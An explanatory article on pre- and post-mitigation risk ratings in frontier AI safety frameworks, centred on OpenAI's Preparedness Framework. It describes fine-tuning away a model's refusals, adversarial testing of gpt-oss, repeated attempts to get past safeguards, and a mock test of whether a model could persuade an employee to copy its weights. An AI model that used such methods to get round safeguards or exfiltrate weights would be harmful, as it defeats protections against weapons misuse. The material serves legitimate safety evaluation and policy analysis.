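# Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk ratings in frontier AI safety frameworks

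## What the two ratings are and why a developer would want both

A developer gives an AI model a pre-mitigation risk rating after testing it without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation risk rating after testing it with them in place. OpenAI built its safety policy around these two ratings from December 2023 until it revised the policy in April 2025. Both ratings cover only severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and not factual errors or offensive replies.

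A pre-mitigation rating describes the risk from what a model could do without safeguards, and a post-mitigation rating describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Suppose a language model can explain, step by step, how to make a dangerous pathogen, but its developer has trained it to refuse. Its pre-mitigation rating is high because refusal training doesn't remove the knowledge, but its post-mitigation rating may be quite low because the model now refuses when a student asks for the instructions.

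### Frameworks, tests and safeguards

These ratings are part of frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs.

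OpenAI set out its approach to catastrophic risk early. Mądry (2023) described it to a US Senate forum on AI on December 6, 2023, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) twelve days later. The company defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people.

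To rate how dangerous a model is, a developer runs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do in a given field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, covers a wide range of them. Automated question sets take few resources and run quickly, but they give limited insight. In the most resource-intensive tests, novices work through a simulated weapons attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

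Refusals interfere with such tests. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, for instance by training it on examples of good refusals. If a model with this training scores zero on a test of weapons knowledge, a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether it refused to answer or knows nothing about weapons. Testers therefore rely on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) to draw out the most a model can do. They may also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

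Refusal training is one mitigation among many. The word covers any measure meant to lower the chance of severe harm, and the measures differ in where they act:

- **In the model.** A developer can filter weapons-related text out of the training data, or try to make the model unlearn it afterwards. Both aim at the ability itself. Refusal training also acts inside the model, but it changes behavior and leaves the ability.
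- **Around the model.** Automated classifiers check requests and answers and can trigger a block when something looks dangerous.
- **On who gets access.** The developer verifies users, or offers a sensitive capability to a small group before anyone else.

None of these mitigations is certain to work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that fairly modest retraining on a small dataset may restore "unlearned" abilities, and it treats the reliability of refusal training as an open question. Developers therefore typically layer several mitigations, which they then have to test both individually and together.

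### The four categories and four levels

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN for short); persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, gather resources and do AI research without people directing it. Each category had the same four levels. In condensed form the definitions were these:

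| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with non-programming work such as translation | Makes operators markedly more productive at key attack tasks, for example by more than halving the time | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Develops exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal |
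| CBRN | No more useful than textbooks and search engines | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or a person with basic training to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human-written content | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
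| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on explicit instruction | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | Completes open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that amount to a significant step toward self-improvement | Survives and replicates on its own, escapes under current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI rated each category separately, and a rise in any one rating was enough to trigger its commitments. It also allowed for "unknown unknowns", dangers it had not yet identified. It called its levels from Medium upward "speculative" and expected to refine them.

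The line between Medium and High mattered most in practice, because OpenAI's rule was to release only models with a post-mitigation level of Medium or below, and to continue developing only those at High or below. For CBRN, the distinction depends largely on who gets the help. A Medium model gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat, for example by supplying tacit knowledge or details of specific suppliers. A High model gives the same kind of assistance to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course). A model also rates High if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat.

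OpenAI drew the line there because experts are few and already have the knowledge and a reputation to lose, so helping them adds a limited amount of danger. It describes opening the field to people with one biology course as a "major increase in accessibility", which is worse for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear ones because the materials are easier to get. OpenAI also rated novel threats High because defenses such as vaccines are weak or missing against them, and because even a feeble new threat suggests that a catastrophic one may follow.

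A Medium rating does not mean a model is safe, since a model at that level can give real help to a trained biologist with bad intentions, and the framework allowed its release. The framework also does not quantify how much improvement is "meaningful". The cybersecurity scale at least offers an example, more than a twofold saving of time, but the CBRN scale has none. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says frameworks of this type have "clear thresholds", which seems generous for CBRN in the 2023 framework. The levels are clearly ordered, but someone still has to judge which level a test result meets.

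The sample tests in the framework illustrate how that would work. In one, which bears on the Medium rating, people with postdoctoral-level training in biology write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some using a search engine and others using a search engine plus an OpenAI model. In another, which bears on the High rating, undergraduates with some biology coursework attempt the same task. OpenAI printed placeholders instead of results for these tests.

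OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations for both ratings "but on different versions of the model". For the pathogen model in the opening example, testers would first give the undergraduates a version without refusals. If those students did far better than classmates who had only a search engine, the pre-mitigation level would be High. The testers would then repeat the exercise with the version that refuses, trying every trick they knew to get past the refusals. If the advantage vanished, the post-mitigation level would be Low, even though the model still had the same knowledge. Both results are possible because OpenAI defined the levels by what a model "provides" or "enables", and a model that reliably refuses provides no help. The second rating could be too low, however, if a trick that the testers did not know about would get past the refusals.

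### What each rating adds

The post-mitigation rating describes the model users meet, with its safeguards on, while the pre-mitigation rating describes how dangerous it could be without them. Suppose two models are both rated Medium after mitigation. One has modest biological knowledge and almost no safeguards, so its pre-mitigation rating is also Medium. The other is rated High before mitigation, and refusals and filters bring it down to Medium. The two look equally risky at release. If somebody then steals the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), the first model is about as dangerous as it was before, but the second becomes more dangerous because the thief leaves the filters behind and can try to train the refusals away.

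A developer that kept only the post-mitigation rating could not anticipate this difference. OpenAI therefore meant the pre-mitigation rating to guide how much security a model needed and to drive work on mitigations. Developing mitigations and hardening a company's network against theft both take time, so a developer has reason to want the pre-mitigation rating early, while the model is still in training.

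If a developer kept only the pre-mitigation rating, two models rated High would look the same even if one had excellent protections and the other had none. The developer would have to release both or withhold both, so good safety work would not affect the decision. OpenAI described the post-mitigation rating as tracking the "net output" of growing capabilities and safety measures.

Risk managers outside AI had long made the same separation under other names. They speak of inherent risk before anyone acts on it and residual risk afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms; one definition in the entry NIST's *residual risk* is the portion of risk remaining after security measures, and NIST's *total risk* gives a counterpart, the potential for an adverse event if nobody takes mitigating action. A closer parallel to OpenAI's scheme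 comes from the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, which sets management rules for US federal agencies. In the 2016 version of its Circular A-123, it told agencies to assess residual risk "using the same assessment standards as the inherent assessment". That is OpenAI's principle of one scale applied twice. (OMB (2026) has since issued a revision that supersedes all earlier versions.)

The 2016 circular included a sample table with risk scores before and after mitigation. In one row, an agency fears that its partners lack the capacity to deliver a program. It offers them technical assistance, and the likelihood of failure drops from High to Medium while the impact stays High. In another row, the agency monitors its contracts to prevent fraud, and neither score changes. A developer's safeguards can likewise be worth having without lowering the rating. OpenAI's scale was coarser than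 the federal one. It combined likelihood and impact into a single level per category, so a reader could not tell from a lower rating alone whether harm had become less likely or less severe.

The larger difference is that a federal manager uses the residual score to decide what else to do about a risk, while OpenAI used it to decide whether a model could be released to the public. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on capability assessments reports that some frameworks instead prescribe the safeguards a model must have once it reaches a dangerous capability, and others call for a second assessment of the overall risk after mitigation. Under both approaches, companies largely judge themselves. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes firms as deciding both whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient.

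So a developer can honestly give the same finished model a pre-mitigation rating of High and a post-mitigation rating of Low. The definitions alone don't determine what to do with the model. That depends on what each rating measures and which one should decide a release.

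## Pre-mitigation risk: what the model could do without safeguards

OpenAI's 2023 framework based the pre-mitigation rating on the "worst known case", meaning a model "specifically tailored" to the danger under test. Testers would evaluate base models, using strong prompts written for the task where appropriate, and also versions fine-tuned for "the particular misuse vector" with no mitigations in place. A base model is usually one that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to act as an assistant, so it may need careful prompting to attempt a task at all.

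Each misuse vector, or route to harm, calls for its own version of the model. Testers might train one copy on laboratory protocols to rate biology and another on break-ins to rate cybersecurity. OpenAI reasoned that such training, tailored prompts, or programs built around the model may draw out more of a particular ability. It promised to use the best elicitation techniques it knew of, but these could not include techniques invented later.

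OpenAI planned to repeat these tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability. That included a new round after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute usually means training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the computation, it counts as a doubling. A training run that raised effective compute tenfold would therefore need at least three rounds of tests, since ten is a little more than three doublings. OpenAI didn't define where this count starts, but the natural reading is the previous round. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, praises the idea of testing at every doubling. Frequent tests also mattered because a High result triggered security requirements that OpenAI had to meet by the time the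 model reached that level.

### Default behavior, helpful-only behavior and the ceiling

How a model behaves for ordinary users can be a very poor guide to its pre-mitigation risk. In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with open weights, which anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI had dropped the pre- and post-mitigation ratings by then, but the experiment follows the 2023 definition closely. One test used long-form questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the experts.

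The gap is sometimes smaller. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused on their cybersecurity tests and that OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Most of their biology tests also drew few refusals, because the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems that stand in for dangerous ones. When the questions don't look harmful, a model's default score may be close to its score without refusals.

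A helpful-only model lets testers get past refusals, but it doesn't meet the 2023 definition because it has had no extra training in pathogens or hacking. A version made for a particular misuse vector would also have that training. The helpful-only version might explain a protocol as well as the original model could if it didn't refuse, while a version trained on thousands of failed experiments might also identify why the protocol doesn't work.

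Even testing a specially trained version doesn't establish the ceiling of what a model can do. Testers report the model's highest score among the elicitation methods they tried, while the ceiling is the highest score that any method could produce. The reported score can therefore equal the ceiling but can't exceed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

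Allowing a model more attempts can be enough to raise its score. A model that usually fails at a task can still be useful to an attacker who can retry many times and needs only one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group privately searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent to an intruder who has to stay hidden on a live system. The most a model could do without safeguards therefore depends partly on who is using it and for what.

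A High result is stronger evidence than a Medium one, because a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, while a failure may mean that the testers used the wrong method. But this holds only if the test is sound. A model with a web browser may find the answers online, and a faulty answer key can inflate its score. A high score on harmless laboratory questions also doesn't prove that the model could help somebody build a weapon.

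### The fine-tuning dispute

OpenAI changed its testing promise when it revised the framework in April 2025. The two versions compare as follows:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests aim at | The worst known case in each category | The high end of what expected attackers could draw out of the model |
| Version under test | Base models, and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse | A version that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, with the best available tools around it |
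| Fine-tuning for misuse | Part of every pre-mitigation assessment | Depends on the access attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
| When to test | Continually, including after every more than twofold rise in effective compute | Before any deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold not covered by existing safeguards, and earlier if forecasts warrant it |

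The new wording does not firmly commit OpenAI to fine-tuning a model for misuse if customers can access it only through OpenAI's servers. It also no longer includes the compute trigger.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the change in a post on X, writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). As he read the new wording, OpenAI would test fine-tuned models only if it planned to release their weights. He said he was "overall happy" to see an update and allowed that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary.

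Adler's word "quietly" seems fair. OpenAI listed twelve changes in the revision, but it described the new text on elicitation as providing "more detail" and didn't mention that the earlier promise was broader. Adler reads the new rule slightly too strictly, because OpenAI gives the release of weights only as an example. OpenAI also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can trigger retesting of an existing model, which matters because some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

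Adler had doubted that OpenAI was keeping its 2023 promise. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing task-specific versions, but he wrote that public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. If he was right, the revision brought the written policy closer to what the company already did. In the comments on his essay, one reader who had worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities recalled warning in 2022 that such tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. Another said that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better tools around it. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

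OpenAI's closest public response to Adler's point addressed a different complaint, that it was cutting its safety testing short. According to The Decoder, the company said there is no standard requirement for processes like fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them transparently. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. These statements don't really answer Adler, since he was holding OpenAI to its own promise, not to an industry standard.

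A better argument for the new wording is that matching the test to the attacker's likely access gives a more realistic picture of the risk from release. A customer who types questions into a chat window can't retrain the model on pathogen data, so testing a retrained model measures a danger that this customer doesn't pose. But the 2023 rating was also meant to guide security, and for that purpose the relevant access is that of a thief who has the weights, even if the company never intends to publish them.

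### What OpenAI found when it attacked its own model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond when a safeguard fails, for example by adding a filter or banning a user. After it publishes the weights, it can no longer do either, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges. Attackers can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore criticize the practice of judging an open release by how often the model refuses unsafe requests, since this measures only the version the developer published. Because an attacker with the weights decides which safeguards stay on, the rating without safeguards comes close to describing the actual risk of release, and a low risk rating with refusals in place means very little.

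For gpt-oss, the researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could gather specialist data and retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developer wants.

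They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and with mild adjustment of the training settings it kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained it for each danger separately:

- **Biology.** The model practiced using a web browser and trained on expert biology data. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the team had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to identify them.
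- **Cybersecurity.** The model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string of text to find. It had a command line and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is rarely written down, but did worse on the other in-house tests. The two scored about the same on four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI reported that every model scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of fixing errors in published lab protocols.

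The cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues saw a slight improvement on professional-level puzzles, but it was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. When asked to carry out an attack from start to finish in simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Many failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

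OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either category even after this training. OpenAI also examined how much the release would add to what was already available, and found that another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI had not given the other models the same adversarial training, so the comparison probably understates their capabilities. The researchers warned against relying on this kind of comparison alone, because a series of releases that each add only a little could still raise open models to High or Critical.

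The experiment gives some support to both sides of the fine-tuning dispute. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that a helpful-only model with good tools would have shown much of the same capability as the specially trained one. In cybersecurity, the model never refused and seldom chose to browse, so neither change helped much. But gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for specialist training to add, and the specialist datasets were fairly small. Such training might add more to another model or in the hands of a better-resourced attacker. OpenAI also had to do the fine-tuning to learn how little it added in this case.

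### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) to examine its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR published its own account. It made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. Seven of the recommendations were about elicitation, six were requests for additional tests, three were requests for other information and one was a proposed mitigation. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix errors in published lab protocols. This focus made sense because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model that passed it might well have counted as High.

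On METR's advice, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance and ran all the models again. It also trained on deliberately damaged protocols because METR had asked for training data closer to the test. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

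That sixth recommendation asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" and later added that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what those thresholds are, how it chose them or how it registered them in advance. This weakens the main result considerably, because an outsider can see that the tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 but can't check how far below High either model was.

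METR also worked under tight limits. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they improved elicitation or testing, concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The review also did not cover some ways that danger might spread. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

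### When the dangerous data was never there

For most safeguards, it is obvious what to test as the pre-mitigation model. Testers can remove a filter or use a version of the model without refusals. But if a developer deletes texts about dangerous pathogens before training begins, no version of the model was trained on them, and it is unclear whether the resulting model counts as pre-mitigation.

Read literally, OpenAI's 2023 framework does not count a model trained on filtered data as a pre-mitigation model. OpenAI listed "redacting training data" among its mitigations and defined pre-mitigation tests as those run without any mitigations. A strict test would therefore require a second version of the model, trained on the full data. Training it would be very expensive, since gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, and would mean creating a more dangerous model just to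 measure the safer one.

The April 2025 wording avoids this problem. OpenAI still lists data filtering as a possible safeguard, but it tests a version of the "deployment candidate model" that doesn't refuse. Testing therefore starts from the filtered model, whose missing knowledge lowers the measured capability. OpenAI treated gpt-oss the same way. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data, cut several biology datasets by about half, and then tested what an attacker could turn the resulting model into.

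Wallace and colleagues tested whether halving the general biology data for gpt-oss had made any difference. They compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict, but it did about as well as o4-mini. The evidence is limited because the models may differ in other ways that affect the result. Halving general biology data is also a much weaker measure than removing every dangerous document.

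For most purposes, it makes sense to treat the filtered model as the pre-mitigation one, provided testers try to restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who steals or downloads the model gets the filtered version, so decisions about security and open release should consider that version's danger. But they may also give it a browser or train it on the documents the developer removed. If that easily restores the ability, the filtering deserves little credit for reducing risk. The gpt-oss team gave its model a browser and new biology data, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training on the deleted documents might have increased the model's abilities further.

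## Post-mitigation risk: what counts as a safeguard and how its effect is measured

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes the test behind the post-mitigation rating in one short paragraph. Testers would repeat the pre-mitigation evaluations with the safeguards in place and again look for the worst known case. Since only the safeguards change between the two rounds, they should account for any drop in the score.

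The worst known case has to mean something slightly different for the post-mitigation rating, though. For the pre-mitigation rating, testers remove the model's refusals and train it for the dangerous capability. Doing that again would leave no safeguards to test, so they have to keep the safeguards on and look for the best way an attacker could get past them. OpenAI didn't say how far they should go. Testers can reasonably try only text prompts if customers can only send text to the model, but they should also test fine-tuning if customers have access to it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, cite several studies in which researchers got past the controls on fine-tuning services.

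Reusing the evaluations also hides a safeguard's effect when the questions look harmless. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a model may answer ordinary laboratory questions that stand in for dangerous ones. A model with safeguards then scores the same as one without them, even if it reliably refuses actual weapons requests.

Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI wanted to compare four commercial models but had no access to versions without safeguards. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough that the models almost never refused to answer. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite these questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

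The results show why ability and compliance need separate figures. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% for ability, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but had lower ability scores in chemistry, at 55% and 45%. If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, o1 might be fit for release through a company's own servers, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. With only 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% is four to six answers, so small differences mean little. The figures cover only the requests as written, and Bowen and colleagues recommend a separate test of how well refusals hold when someone tries to get past them.

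### The illustrative Scorecard

OpenAI's 2023 framework includes a mock Scorecard, with invented risk levels, to show how the two ratings would look side by side.

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Cybersecurity, CBRN and unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

In the persuasion row, the imaginary model is rated Medium before mitigation because it persuades about as well as an op-ed or a conversation with a typical person. Its political articles change readers' beliefs significantly more than human-written ones do, and so do long conversations in which it plays a "digital friend". Mitigations reduce its persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. The other persuasion tests find nothing concerning even before mitigation. For example, the model can't write a convincing phishing email, and no employee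 agrees to copy its weights.

In the autonomy row, the model can buy server space when testers give it extensive scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). With some help, it can also complete a share of the jobs on a freelance website. After mitigation it fails at both, so it is rated Low, the level for models that only take single actions on explicit instruction.

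OpenAI doesn't say which mitigations produced these drops, and it is hard to think of ones that would. A model trained to refuse political propaganda declines to write the article rather than writing a mediocre one, and it would presumably remain just as persuasive on other topics. The drop in the autonomy row is stranger, because a developer would want to block only the dangerous chains of actions, since a model that can't chain actions together is useless as an agent. The model would then still be able to do what the definition of Medium describes.

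The categories rated Low before mitigation don't show whether safeguards work, because there was no elevated risk to reduce. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing refusals even in this case. If a harmless model readily agrees to dangerous requests, the developer's safeguards may not be ready for a more capable successor.

One entry under persuasion, unlike the rest, uses evidence about customers that no test of a model could supply. It gives the share of users who use the model for political persuasion and reports that OpenAI has found no electoral campaigns relying on it. OpenAI listed observed misuse and red-teaming by outsiders (attempts to make the model misbehave) among the sources for updating the Scorecard, but gave no rule for how much such evidence should change a risk level.

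### Rating risk on a scale of abilities

OpenAI defined most of its risk levels by what a "model can" do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), however, gives the standard definition of risk from safety engineering, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The likelihood and severity of harm depend on a model's abilities, but also on how many people try to misuse it, how long they persist and what obstacles they face.

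The mismatch between abilities and risk matters little for the pre-mitigation rating, because the abilities of a model without safeguards are a fair proxy for its danger. It matters more for the post-mitigation rating, because most safeguards make an ability harder to access without reducing it, and a scale of abilities doesn't capture that change well.

A model that can teach a biology student to make a pathogen might, with safeguards, refuse 999 of every 1,000 such requests and fully help with the other one. Under a literal reading of the definitions, its level is High because it can still do what High describes, but judged by what nearly all users get, its level is Low. Medium means that a model gives experts useful help with a known threat. That doesn't describe this model, though a committee looking for a compromise might well choose it. The definitions fit such a model loosely enough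 to allow a lenient reading that makes release easier.

In the CBRN category, the levels mostly depend on the help a model provides, so safeguards that limit this help can more easily count toward a lower rating. The definitions for persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomy use the word "can" at nearly every level, so a strict reader could credit only mitigations that remove the ability itself, such as filtering the training data.

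*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to give the post-mitigation rating a clear meaning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, a developer has to show that a dangerous model with safeguards poses no more risk than a less capable model without any. A post-mitigation rating of Medium would then mean that the model with its safeguards is as risky as a Medium model without safeguards.

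This only works if both models can be compared in the same unit, so Clymer and colleagues first convert each level into expected harm, such as deaths per year. OpenAI made no such conversion in 2023. When it revised the framework in 2025, it moved the evidence on safeguards into separate Safeguards Reports, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

### Safeguards that a test of the model leaves out

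The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters on requests and answers, stop people who have access to a model from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time.

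A test run on a model measures its refusals, and also its filters if the testers attach them. It doesn't measure the effect of banning suspicious accounts, because the company has no reason to ban its own testers. It also doesn't measure identity checks, human review of flagged conversations or quick fixes for reported weaknesses. These safeguards may account for much of the reduction in risk in practice. The threat of a ban or a report to the police gives an attacker a reason to stop that a refusal alone doesn't.

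This problem affected OpenAI's own list of mitigations, which included "restricting deployment to trusted users". A note to the deployment rule said that limiting release to trusted parties could be an effective way to bring a High model back to Medium. Suppose OpenAI had a model that was rated High for biology and refused nothing, and offered it only to forty vetted vaccine laboratories. The post-mitigation test would give undergraduates the same model as the pre-mitigation test, and they would write the same dangerous plans. The rating would stay High, although hardly anyone who wanted to misuse the model could get access to it.

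Changing the testers could partly fix the method. If only experienced scientists have access, the test should measure how much the model helps experienced scientists. On the CBRN scale, helping experts with a known threat is rated Medium and giving beginners the same help is rated High, so restricting access would lower the rating without any change to the model. But a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat is also rated High, and vetting wouldn't reduce that risk unless it also screened for intent. OpenAI didn't propose changing the testers. It said that the two ratings would differ in which version of the model was tested.

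Without such an adjustment, the Safety Advisory Group would have to go beyond the test result and judge how likely a vetted customer is to misuse the model or let someone else into the account. That judgment is sensible but more subjective than a test score, and an outsider reading "Medium" on the Scorecard couldn't tell whether the rating came from the score or the judgment.

Security measures raise the same difficulty. OpenAI counted "containment measures", such as limiting which employees can access the weights, as mitigations. These protect against theft but don't change the model's answers.

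### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An unprotected model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. The protected version complies with 5% of attempts, and when it complies it does as well as the unprotected one. An attacker with one task in mind keeps asking until the model complies or the attempts run out. After *n* attempts, the chance of success is

0.60 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

where 0.95ⁿ is the chance that the model refuses *n* times in a row.

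| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.60 | 60% |
| One attempt | 0.60 × 0.05 | 3% |
| Fifty independent attempts | 0.60 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) | about 55% |
| A ban after five attempts | 0.60 × (1 − 0.95⁵) | about 14% |

The formula assumes that the model either can or can't do a given task, so repeated attempts only help against refusals and the result never exceeds 60%. If a second answer could succeed where the first had failed, fifty attempts would give about 78%, and five would still give about 14%.

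OpenAI attached no percentages to its levels, so suppose the unprotected score of 60% counts as High. A tester who asks for each task once finds a success rate of 3% and may conclude that the model gives almost no help, which would make it Low. Another tester allows fifty tries and gets 55%, which is so close to the unprotected score that the level should stay High. With the ban, the success rate is 14%. Someone could argue for Medium because most attackers fail, or for High because a one-in-seven chance of success with a mass-casualty weapon is still alarming.

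The model is the same in these cases. The rating depends on how many attempts the testers allow, and OpenAI's framework didn't fix that number. Its instruction to look for the worst known case supports using the 55% figure, at least until the company can show that its bans work. Testers can't get the 14% figure by testing the model alone, because the service around it imposes the limit of five attempts.

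A ban's effect also depends on how well identity checks stop a banned user from opening new accounts. An attacker who can open ten accounts has fifty attempts again and is back at 55%. Bans do more against long projects. At a 5% compliance rate, each answer takes twenty attempts on average, so a project that needs ten answers takes about 200 attempts and would use up forty accounts.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same 5% chance of compliance whatever happened before. Real refusals don't work like that. For example, the model might always comply with five tasks in a hundred and never with the other 95. The average is still 5%, but an attacker gains nothing from asking again, so the result after fifty attempts is the same as after one, 3%. A service that watches for repeated suspicious requests might make later attempts even less likely to succeed.

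Attackers also learn, which pushes the figure the other way. Someone who finds an approach that works can use it again and may publish it, after which other people start with a compliance rate far above 5%. The risk then depends little on the average rate measured before release and much more on how long it takes someone to find a reliable way past the safeguards.

### What a sound test has to include

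Under the UK institute's principles, developers should first write down what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. A developer that skips this step can't tell whether a test result is good enough, since safeguards that stop a casual user may not delay a well-funded group. Clymer and colleagues choose a fairly weak opponent for their example, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so their argument wouldn't cover a state weapons program.

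The developer measures effort instead of a compliance rate. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps an attacker would need help with. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers to all of them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's, and records how much help each member has obtained after each hour of work. This produces a curve for each member, which shows learning because it climbs steeply once the member finds an approach that works on many requests.

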